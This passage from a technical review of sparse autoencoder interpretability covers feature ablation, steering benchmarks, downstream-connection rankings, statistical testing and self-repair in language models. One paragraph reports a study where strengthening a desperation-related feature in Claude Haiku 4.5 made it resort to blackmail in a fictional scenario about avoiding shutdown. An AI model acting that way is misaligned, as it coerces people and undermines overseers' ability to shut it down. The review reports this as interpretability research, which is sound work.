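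One control is to ask different questions with the same group. On questions about China, the Nigeria group produced "Abuja" for the capital, "Naira" for the currency and "English" for the language. If the edit only wrote in "Abuja", all three answers would have been "Abuja", so later layers must combine the group with the question. This doesn't show that the model relies on the group when nobody intervenes. The ablations are better evidence for that.

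Country exchanges worked best when the researchers raised each feature by a tenth of its highest observed activation, far less than the clamps of 5 or 10 times the maximum used on Claude 3 Sonnet. Raising each feature by a quarter of its maximum succeeded only 22% of the time. These fractions understate the total change because the edit affects many features in many layers.

Deng, Hu and colleagues also replaced the original activation with the SAE's output, which deletes the reconstruction error along with the ablated features. If losing that error had caused most of the effects, unrelated answers should have suffered as well. But after they ablated feature groups from the country task, the model still correctly answered all the verb questions, 93% of the translation questions and all the questions about other pairs of countries and relations. Ablating the verb groups lowered accuracy to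 between 63% and 73% on all three tasks, so those groups are much less specific.

A comparison with random features would help show whether an effect comes from what a group of features represents or from the disturbance of a large edit. The main experiments on countries don't include a comparison with random groups of the same size. In Delisle and Tan's agreement test, random sets of five features never succeeded, even at double strength. Doubling the strength of the edits with chosen features raised the success rate from 9% to 49% in GPT-2 and from 65% to 79% in Gemma 2 2B. But only the normal-strength edits copy activations that the model produced on a real prompt, so the additional successes are weaker evidence of how the model normally chooses the verb.

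## Two "green" features that look alike and act differently

Two features with nearly the same labels and top-activating examples can have different effects on the output, so researchers can't rely on these alone to choose which features to remove or swap.

Anthropic's interpretability team published a simple example in May 2026 in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026). The researchers asked a language model for the colour of grass in one word. Two transcoder features, A and B, were active on the same token of the prompt and lie in similar middle layers. Both have top-activating examples from code that mentions green, and the tokens they most strongly promote are all related to green. Inhibiting feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting feature A left it unchanged.

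Inhibiting feature A changes the model's answer to a different question, which asks for the hex value of green. Web pages often write colours as six-character hexadecimal codes, in which each pair of characters gives the amount of red, green or blue. The model normally answers 00FF00, which is pure green, but with feature A inhibited it answered 0000FF, which is blue. The example shows that A isn't needed for the word "Green", but Goel and colleagues don't report what inhibiting feature B does to the hex question, so it doesn't show whether B is needed for the code.

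### Downstream connections

Without the hex question, feature A would have looked irrelevant to the model's output. Goel and colleagues looked at the later features that each feature influences so they wouldn't need to guess the right prompt.

The starting point is the virtual weight between two features, $V_{ij}$. It is the dot product of what the earlier feature $i$ writes to the residual stream with the encoder vector of the later feature $j$, and it is the same on every prompt. Virtual weights alone are a poor guide because many of them are accidental products of superposition, and some link features that are never active together. The researchers therefore weighted each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

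$$\text{weighted connection}_{ij} = V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

$a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. The fraction is the earlier feature's average activation, weighted toward the tokens where the later feature is strongest.

Suppose a green feature has activations of 4, 4, 0 and 0 on four tokens. A later feature that promotes the word "green" has activations of 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the virtual weight between them is 0.5. The fraction is 4, so the weighted connection is 4 × 0.5 = 2. An unrelated later feature might have a virtual weight of 3 but activations of 0, 0, 5 and 1. Its weighted connection is zero because it is never active on the same token as the green feature.

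In this ranking, feature A's strongest connections lead to features that predict the next digits of a hex code or activate on code that sets a colour. Feature B's strongest connections lead to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". These connections match the effects of inhibiting each feature.

The measure leaves out any influence that travels through attention to another token. It also handles suppression badly, because a feature that reliably switches another off is seldom active at the same time. Because the measure depends so heavily on joint activity, a tiny virtual weight can still rank near the top.

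### A ranking test with ten groups

Goel and colleagues collected 10 groups of three to five features to test whether downstream connections help beyond one example. The features in each group look alike, but only one of them changes the model's answer to a particular prompt when inhibited.

One group of three features comes from the question "What is the color of a sapphire?" All three seem related to blue, but one appears to represent colour in general and another the trio of red, green and blue used in colour codes. Only the third is consistently connected to naming the colour blue, and inhibiting it changed the answer from "blue" to "red".

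The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 different information about the features in each group and asked it to rank them from most to least likely to change the answer. They repeated each ranking with the features in different orders. If the correct feature came in place $r$ out of $n$, its normalised rank was $(r-1)/(n-1)$, so first place scored 0, last place 1, and random ranking averaged 0.5.

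| Information about each feature | Mean normalised rank |
|---|---:|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and top output tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| Examples, output tokens and downstream features | 0.355 |

Downstream features helped more than output tokens did, but even with all three kinds of information, Claude's score was closer to that of a random ranking than to a perfect one. The researchers had picked features that look alike, which largely guaranteed a poor result from examples and output tokens. Ten groups is also a small sample. If the correct feature in one group moved from last place to first, the mean would shift by about 0.1, more than the whole improvement from adding downstream features to the examples.

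Goel and colleagues also tried the method on several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested the features in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. One feature's connections suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern only talk about desperation. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail, and strengthening the others had no effect.

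### Input features and output features

A year earlier, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) had proposed a more general distinction in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* between input features, which mainly track patterns in the text the model reads, and output features, which have a recognisable effect on the tokens it produces. The researchers defined a score for each role.

Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature most strongly promotes along the direct path to the output. Call this set $M$. For the input score, the researchers took up to 100 pieces of text on which the feature is strongly active and found the most active token in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the score is the share of them that are also in $M$:

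$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap M|}{|T|}$$

The output score requires an intervention. The researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature by 10 times the largest feature activation on that prompt. They then found the highest-ranked token in $M$, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and compared it with the same measure in a normal run:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

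$|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose it is 100,000 and the feature promotes "hair". Without steering, the token ranks 2,000th with a probability of 0.00001. After steering, it ranks first with a probability of 0.8, so the output score is almost exactly 0.8. The rank makes little difference in practice, since any token with a substantial probability also ranks near the top.

A feature in layer 8 is active on forms of the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Weak steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes forms of "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

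Arad and colleagues calculated the scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between usually had low scores of both kinds. Most features had at least one score near zero, and only a few scored high on both.

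Steering with those few often had unexpected effects. One has "contact" as its top promoted token, but steering with it filled the text with "lenses", and another, which promotes forms of "long", produced "term". These features seem to indicate that a certain word has just appeared, so strengthening them promotes the word that usually follows it.

A feature with a low input score can still be easy to interpret, because a feature that helps predict a word is often active just before it, on different tokens from those it promotes. The Arabic-script feature, for example, is usually active on the second half of a letter and strongly promotes the first half of the next one. A feature can also be important despite low scores on both measures. The Texas features in the attribution graph for "Austin" worked partly through later features, and a score based on directly promoted tokens can miss this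 kind of effect.

### Steering scores on AxBench

The distinction matters for a dispute over whether SAE features are useful for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with a range of other methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The researchers took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of SAE features and tried to make the model include each concept in its replies to ordinary instructions.

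Another language model gave every reply a score of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and being fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. The overall score is zero if any of the three is zero, as when a reply repeats the concept but ignores the instruction. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength that scored best on five instructions and tested it on five others.

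SAE features averaged 0.165, compared with 0.894 for asking the model to include the concept and 0.615 for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Difference-in-means, which builds a direction from average activations, also scored higher, at 0.239. Templeton and colleagues had built such directions for comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Features usually did better in that earlier comparison, but its directions came from only one or two examples of each kind of text, while Wu and colleagues used 72.

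Wu and colleagues tested a way to label features better. Instead of relying on the published label, they searched for the feature whose activations best separated text with the concept from text without it. They measured detection as the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Choosing features this way raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A feature that detects a concept well can therefore still be poor at making the model produce it.

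### Selecting features by their output

Arad and colleagues suspected that AxBench had tested many input features. They repeated the steering test on two layers of Gemma 2 9B and discarded features with low output scores. The first five rows of the table show scores that Wu and colleagues published. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction from labelled examples for both detection and steering.

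| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the published SAE scores. But when they repeated the original test, they got much higher scores even before discarding any features. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge could explain the difference. Compared with their repeated test, selecting features improved the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31.

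The rows also cover different concepts, because discarding a feature removes its concept from the average. The selected features are therefore tested on an easier set of concepts than the other methods were. Someone who wants to steer towards a discarded concept still needs another feature or method. The output score still identifies features that steer better. In a separate test that counted how often a feature's promoted tokens appeared in the steered text, discarding the same number of features at random gave no significant improvement.

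Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got similar gains mainly by changing the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its topics. A feature counted as predicting a tag if it was active on a large enough share of a post's tokens. They scored each feature-tag pair on specificity and sensitivity, dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs for each forum. On several forums, the features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though worse than prompting.

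Removing the output score from this procedure made only a modest difference, which surprised the researchers. This also seems to conflict with the AxBench result that choosing better detectors didn't improve steering. The type of label may partly explain why the results differ. Tags such as "baseball" describe a whole post, and a post about baseball tends to stay on the subject, so a feature that tracks the topic also helps predict the next words. Common topics may also be easier to steer towards. Prompting scored higher with these labels too, but most of the remaining gap between prompting and SAEs on including the concept disappeared.

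### Token confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, proposed a selection method that doesn't depend on a feature's promoted tokens. It measures how much strengthening a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token. For the $k$ most likely tokens, they define

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_j$$

and subtract the normal value from the value after steering. They used $k=1$, so only the probability of the top token counts. If steering raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, $C_1$ falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. Despite the name "token confidence", a lower value means that the model is more confident. The researchers looked for features with a large change in either direction.

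They trained 90 SAEs of five designs and six levels of sparsity on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B, and scored steering as in AxBench:

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over selection by output score. That figure matches the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. In Gemma 2 2B, the average gains were 146% and 75%. Comparing the scores in the table directly gives smaller improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. The new method may also have benefited because the researchers divided the features into tiers by the size of the change, tested the tiers for steering and kept the best for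 each SAE.

The change in confidence does not show which token became more likely, so it identifies features with strong effects whether or not those effects match a label. The AxBench score then tests for the labelled concept.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are better for steering. They again based the interpretability score on how well a language model's labels predicted when the features were active. They compared the SAEs in pairs using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the SAE with the higher interpretability score always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse and 0 if it steers better half the time. Before selection by confidence, the correlation was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, ignoring ties. After selection, it fell to 0.08, which is statistically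 indistinguishable from zero.

This comparison relates each SAE's average interpretability to the steering performance of its selected features. It shows that a high interpretability score is a poor reason to choose one SAE over another for steering, but it doesn't test whether the more interpretable of two selected features steers better.

### One feature, different effects

Both selection scores come from steering a feature on a prompt chosen in advance. The hex feature shows the weakness of this approach, since it affected the answer only when the question asked for a code. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a feature's effect varies across contexts, using a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis.

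The researchers ablated the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded the change in all the logits each time. If $\Delta_c$ is the change in context $c$ and there are $n$ contexts, the average agreement between them is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c \ne c'} \cos(\Delta_c, \Delta_{c'})$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature pushes the logits in nearly the same direction in every context. If two contexts give the same direction and a third gives a perpendicular one, the agreement is 1/3. Unlike Duan's stability measure, this one counts opposite effects as disagreement. When a feature's effects had no single direction, the researchers looked for other patterns, such as effects that stay within a few dimensions.

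The study compared two kinds of feature in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using three types of SAE. The first kind, called value-like, carries fixed information, such as the country a city is in. The second, called pointer-like, supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as finding an earlier sequence of words and copying the word that came after it. The study classed a feature as pointer-like if it was active in at least 90% of the examples of such a task.

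These pointer-like features affect the model's accuracy in a task where the prompt assigns a label to each of several sets of arbitrary words, and the model has to give the right label when a set appears again. Ablating nine of the features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

But only 3 of the 239 pointer-like features had a consistent direction of effect. Another 3 had effects confined to a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of these patterns. A feature that helps the model copy a word can do the same job each time while changing different logits, because it should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

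The value-like features were only slightly more orderly. Of the 10,632 that were active in enough contexts, only 25 had a single consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of SAE, had some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. For example, removing a feature for France might make other countries more likely in one sentence and other languages more likely in another. Hoang and colleagues compared runs that both used the SAE's reconstruction without its error, so these figures apply to a slightly altered model.

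If a feature's effect depends on the prompt, it makes sense to estimate the effect on that prompt. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives an example from Gemma 2 9B, which gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method based on activations selected 39 features for the task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the answer. Ablating the 23rd, a much smaller edit, raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering it. A gradient-based estimate, like the attributions for "Sacramento", came close to the real effect in both cases.

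The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, but they also tested the estimates on four combinations of model and SAE. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases. A regression of the answer's probability on the feature's activation was correct in 17–35% of cases, which is worse than guessing. This may be partly because the regression used only the last token and so predicted no change for features active only earlier in the prompt.

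## Mass removal tests in open models

Researchers picked the features in the "Sacramento" and "green" examples by hand, so those results don't show how often features affect the output. In 2026, two groups used fixed rules to choose features in open models and ablated them in large numbers.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, screened 3.9 million features from six models. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) belong to three families, each trained differently: GemmaScope, grouped with a similar set for GPT-2 Small; LlamaScope; and a set of BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the number of active features across a batch of tokens. Only a small fraction of the features were then ablated, and the breakdown of ablation effects by type of word covers 26,594 features.

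### Features for a single token

A single-token feature activates on one vocabulary item, such as "triangle", and its variants. The experimenter therefore knows which logit to measure without relying on a written label or guessing the right prompt. The experimenter can also easily find the feature for the same token in another dictionary and compare the two.

Cho and colleagues first searched for these features by examining each feature's 20 top-activating tokens. If the two highest activations are $v_1$ and $v_2$, the gap ratio is $(v_1 - v_2)/v_1$, so activations of 10 and 6 give 0.4. A feature qualified if its gap ratio was at least 0.3, one word and its variants made up at least 60% of the 20 tokens, and the token was a complete word.

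In GPT-2 Small, 364 features qualified, and 331 of them were in the first layer. This fits the idea that the first layer mainly records which token is present, before attention brings in much context. The 364 features are 0.12% of the features across all twelve layers. The study reports 1.48% because it divides the count from all twelve layers by the size of one layer's dictionary.

This search found almost no single-token features in LlamaScope, whose conversion from TopK to JumpReLU had altered the activations. The researchers therefore chose features for the ablations with a second rule, based on weights. They compared each feature's decoder vector with every token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the start of the residual stream. They kept a feature if its highest cosine similarity to any token was above 0.2 and the gap between its highest and second-highest similarities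 was larger than for 99% of the layer's features.

The second rule selected 2,872 features in Llama 3.1 8B, with at least 280 in each of the first five layers and at most 64 in any layer from the ninth onwards. The features it selected in Gemma 2 2B were spread more evenly across layers. The rule limits how uneven the spread can be, since it selects at most about 1% of the features in any layer.

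### Ablation against matched controls

Cho and colleagues ablated each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 short passages of web text, leaving the reconstruction error in place, and averaged the change in the logit of the feature's own token. For comparison, they ablated random features from the same dictionary that weren't single-token features and whose mean activation was within a factor of two of the tested feature's. They measured the effect of these ablations at the same positions and on the same token.

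Matching the activations matters because a larger edit usually changes the output more, whatever the feature represents. Across 303 feature ablations in Pythia-410M, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.896 between a feature's activation and the change in the model's predictions.

Single-token features usually did more damage than their controls. In Gemma 2 2B, the rank-biserial correlation, a measure of effect size, was between 0.56 and 0.70. For paired data, this measure ranks the pairs from the smallest difference in damage to the largest. It is the sum of the ranks of pairs in which the single-token feature did more damage, minus the sum of the other ranks, divided by the sum of all the ranks. If there are four pairs and the control does more damage in the two with the smallest differences, the result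 is $(3 + 4 - 1 - 2)/10 = 0.4$. A value of 0 means no overall tendency, and 1 means the single-token feature always does more damage.

The correlation was 0.69 to 0.83 among the quarter of features with the highest activations and 0.27 to 0.43 among the quarter with the lowest, so the effect isn't confined to very active features.

These figures measure how consistent the difference is, but not how large. With the GemmaScope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the median ablation lowered the token's logit by only 0.0024, which reduces its odds by about 0.24%. Across the models, ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of features for numbers, but for only 13% of features for content nouns, which made up half the sample.

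The effect on the final logit also grew with depth. In the same dictionaries, the mean drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Across the Gemma models, ablating early features disturbed the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much as ablating late ones. The disturbance is totaled over all following layers, and early features have more of them, which probably explains part of the difference.

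The choice of logit limits what the test can show about next-token prediction. A feature for "triangle" is active at the word "triangle" in the text, and the test measures the logit for "triangle" as the next word. The feature could help the model predict the word that actually follows without affecting that logit.

Another concern is that the second rule selects decoder vectors that point towards the token's embedding, so removing one might lower the token's logit regardless of what the feature does. The researchers therefore tried controls with the most similar alignment they could find. Single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers. But in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, the controls lowered the logit by 1.318 on average, against 1.908 for the single-token features. Hardly any other features in that layer were as closely aligned, so the controls were poorly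 matched and alignment may explain even more of the effect.

### Many tests at once

Cho and colleagues tested 208 layers in seven combinations of model and dictionary. With so many tests, some will look significant by chance. If a researcher tests 10,000 features that have no effect and accepts every p-value below 0.05, about 500 will pass. If another 200 features have real effects and all pass, about 500 of the 700 discoveries will be false.

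The false discovery rate is the expected share of discoveries that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which the study used, keeps this rate below a chosen level $q$. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accept the first $k$ results. Suppose five tests give 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.20. With $q = 0.05$, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three results pass. The fourth would have passed without the correction.

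After correction, 178 of the 208 layers (86%) showed a significantly larger drop for single-token features than for controls. At a false discovery rate of 5%, we would expect at most about nine of these 178 to be false discoveries. A significant result means that a layer's single-token features tend to do more damage when removed than controls do, but it doesn't identify which of those features matter.

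To identify them, a researcher has to test each feature separately, which takes many more tests. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that ablation gives evidence that a feature matters but doesn't solve the problem of testing thousands at once.

Researchers also often check results as they come in and stop once the results look convincing. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, explains that ordinary confidence intervals aren't valid under this practice, because they assume a sample size fixed in advance. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

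One solution treats the evidence as winnings from a series of fair bets. The tester starts with a capital of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever ablating the feature does more damage than ablating its control, and halves it whenever the control does more. If the feature has no effect, either result is equally likely in each pair, so the capital doesn't grow on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the feature does more damage in each of the first eight pairs, the capital reaches 25.6, which is evidence against the assumption of no effect at the 5% level no matter how often the tester checked the results.

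*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML 2026) presented a method of this kind for SAE features. The method uses paired ablations to accumulate evidence for each feature, measured by an e-value. A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then accepts the $k$ features with the largest e-values if each is at least $m/(kq)$, where $m$ is the number of features tested and $q$ is the target false discovery rate. This controls the false discovery rate even if the features' results depend on one another, and the tester can stop at any sample size.

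Khera tested 89 candidate features on the name task in GPT-2 Small, and the method accepted six at a false discovery rate of 5%. The formula required each of the six to have an e-value of at least 297. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs, an older method that compares each feature with a synthetic substitute, accepted none on the same data. The 83 rejected features may still be relevant, since a small effect may need more data to reach the threshold.

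### Recovery and the choice of dictionary

Cho and colleagues also measured what they call recovery. They ranked all tokens at the ablated layer, before and after ablation, using the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. A feature counted as recovered if its token's average rank after ablation was no worse than twice its original rank, with some allowance for tokens near the top.

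| Model and dictionary | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in logit | Recovery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
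| DeepSeek-R1 8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

The researchers conclude that LlamaScope features are locally redundant, meaning that other features hold the same information. Ablation also significantly changed the token's logit-lens reading in a later layer for 92–100% of the layers tested with GemmaScope and BatchTopK, but for only 31–34% with LlamaScope.

The name "recovery" is misleading, because the measurement is taken at the edited layer, before later layers process the edit. It shows only that the rest of the stream still keeps the token at a similar rank, and a fall from 3,000th to 5,900th place counts as recovery. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest recovery but also by far the largest median drop in the final logit, 0.3744. A drop of that size reduces the token's odds by about 31%, so a feature that is redundant by this measure can still affect the output.

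Dictionaries may differ partly because they divide the same information among different numbers of features. Suppose the stream contains a token's direction with strength 6. One dictionary may represent it with a single feature of activation 6, and another with three features of activation 2. Ablating one feature removes the whole direction in the first case but only a third of its strength in the second, although the model is identical. In TopK SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, removing one feature caused a mean drop of 0.152 with 25 active features per token and 0.036 with 100.

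The study doesn't establish why LlamaScope differs from GemmaScope. No model in it has dictionaries from both families, so the difference could come from the models themselves. Cho and colleagues also compared dictionaries on the same model. For 627 matched pairs, removing the BatchTopK feature worsened its token's rank more than removing the GemmaScope feature, which uses JumpReLU. In a smaller comparison with dictionaries of equal size, removing JumpReLU features worsened the rank more than removing TopK features. Because the two comparisons gave opposite results for JumpReLU, they argue that the activation function alone can't explain the differences between families, and that the rest of the training recipe is the most likely cause.

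The direction also depends on the measure. In the experiment that varied the number of active features, three of the four TopK dictionaries lowered the logit more than any JumpReLU dictionary did.

Single-token ablations show most clearly that the choice of dictionary matters. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, ablating the GemmaScope feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's logit by 0.38, which reduces its odds by 32%. Ablating the BatchTopK feature for the same token lowered the logit by 2.72, a 93% reduction in the odds. A small effect in one dictionary therefore can't show that the model doesn't need the information, and a large effect may not appear with another dictionary.

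### Features flagged from their weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, chose features by the tokens they promote. They used each feature's logit weights as its scores for the tokens in the vocabulary, and flagged the feature if these scores met three conditions:

- The ten highest-scoring tokens are spelled similarly. For two tokens, the similarity is one minus the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. "Trust" and "distrust" score $1 - 3/8 = 0.625$.
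- The embeddings of those ten tokens have a high average cosine similarity.
- The scores have low entropy over the top 100 tokens, which means that a few tokens stand out.

The cut-offs were the median values in the layer two-thirds of the way through the model. In Gemma 2 9B, about 26% of features passed all three tests, averaged over layers. One of these features promotes "your" in several languages, and another promotes words such as "freezer" and "chilled". In Llama 3.1 8B, the share that passed rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last.

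Liu and Deng tested whether flagged features affect the output by sampling 100 of them from each of eight layers in both models. For each feature, they ran the model on the text that activates it most strongly, stopping at the token where its activation peaks. They then ablated the feature and measured the logit of its top token. Each control was an unflagged feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length.

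The median change in the logit ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across the 16 layers for the flagged features, and from 0.02 to 0.12 for the controls. The flagged feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. In layer 40 of Gemma 2 9B, the medians were 7.13 and 0.03.

These effects are much larger than the medians that Cho and colleagues report, but the conditions are more favourable. Each feature is tested only on the prompt that activates it most strongly, and the measured token is the one its weights promote most. The controls are also weaker than they appear, because Liu and Deng matched only the length of the decoder vector. The size of an edit is that length multiplied by the activation, so if the flagged feature has a peak activation of 80 and the control has an activation of 4, the flagged feature's edit is 20 times as large. The experiment confirms that the weights indicate which token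 a feature will affect. It doesn't show how much of the gap between flagged features and controls would remain if the edits were equal in size, or how important the feature is in ordinary text.

Some features influence the model without promoting any recognisable token. Liu and Deng used the weights of the next attention layer to predict which features affect where a position attends. Ablating these features changed the attention pattern more than ablating controls did, with median ratios between 43 and 2,161. A test that measures only one token's logit could miss this effect.

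### Self-repair

A feature can also seem unimportant because later parts of the model make up for its removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They also found late MLP layers that normally make the model's top token less likely.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for individual attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the correct token's logit without going through later components. Self-repair is the gap between the actual change in the logit and the change in the direct effect:

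$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to a logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary training text. It usually replaced only part of the head's direct contribution, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded that contribution.

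Part of the repair, perhaps 30%, comes from layer normalisation and doesn't require later components to take over the head's role. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides it by a smaller number and everything left in it grows. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling enlarges the stream by 2%. The removal lowers the logit by $1.02 \times 0.5 = 0.51$, but the rescaling adds $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

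In other cases, specific components compensate for the ones removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied three of the name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small. The correct name normally leads the other name by 2.57 logits, and ablating all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensate. Ablating the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

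Ablating one head at a time can underestimate both the main heads and the backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component until the main component is removed. They therefore removed the three main heads and measured how much each remaining head's ablation effect grew. When they ranked heads by this growth, a known backup came above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

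Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something fails. They argue that many later components constantly oppose an earlier signal, and that removing the signal also removes the opposition. They tested this by gradually changing one or two important neurons while four models judged statements true or false. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the neurons' signal, a later component's contribution to the correct answer should follow a straight line:

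$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda = 1$ is the normal signal, $\lambda = -1$ is the signal for the opposite answer, and "own" is the component's contribution at the midpoint. A negative slope $\gamma$ means the component opposes the signal. If own is 1 and $\gamma$ is −2, the component normally contributes −1 but contributes 1 at $\lambda = 0$, so it appears to compensate. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted results at intermediate strengths that Ahmad and colleagues hadn't used to fit them. They tested only this task and a set of heads in the name task, so other cases of self-repair may work differently.

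Their analysis also shows that setting a neuron to zero may not remove its signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, so the neutral value is 2. Zero is below the value for "false", so ablation pushes the model towards "false" on both statements and strengthens the existing signal on the false one. The same could happen with an SAE feature that is active on both statements. If a feature is active on only one of them, zero is its value on the other.

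Most of this evidence concerns heads and neurons, but ablating an SAE feature changes the same residual stream, so later components can respond in the same way. Removing several related features together, as Hoang and colleagues did, can reveal effects that single ablations miss. It can still miss a backup outside the set, including one that the dictionary doesn't represent.

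## Control tests with random dictionaries and known features

Mass ablations compare the features under test with matched controls from the same dictionary. This comparison can show that some features matter more than others, but not whether the dictionary learned anything about the model that a random one would lack. To find out, researchers have repeated the usual tests with a randomised model or SAE. They have also trained SAEs on artificial data with known features.

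### Random models

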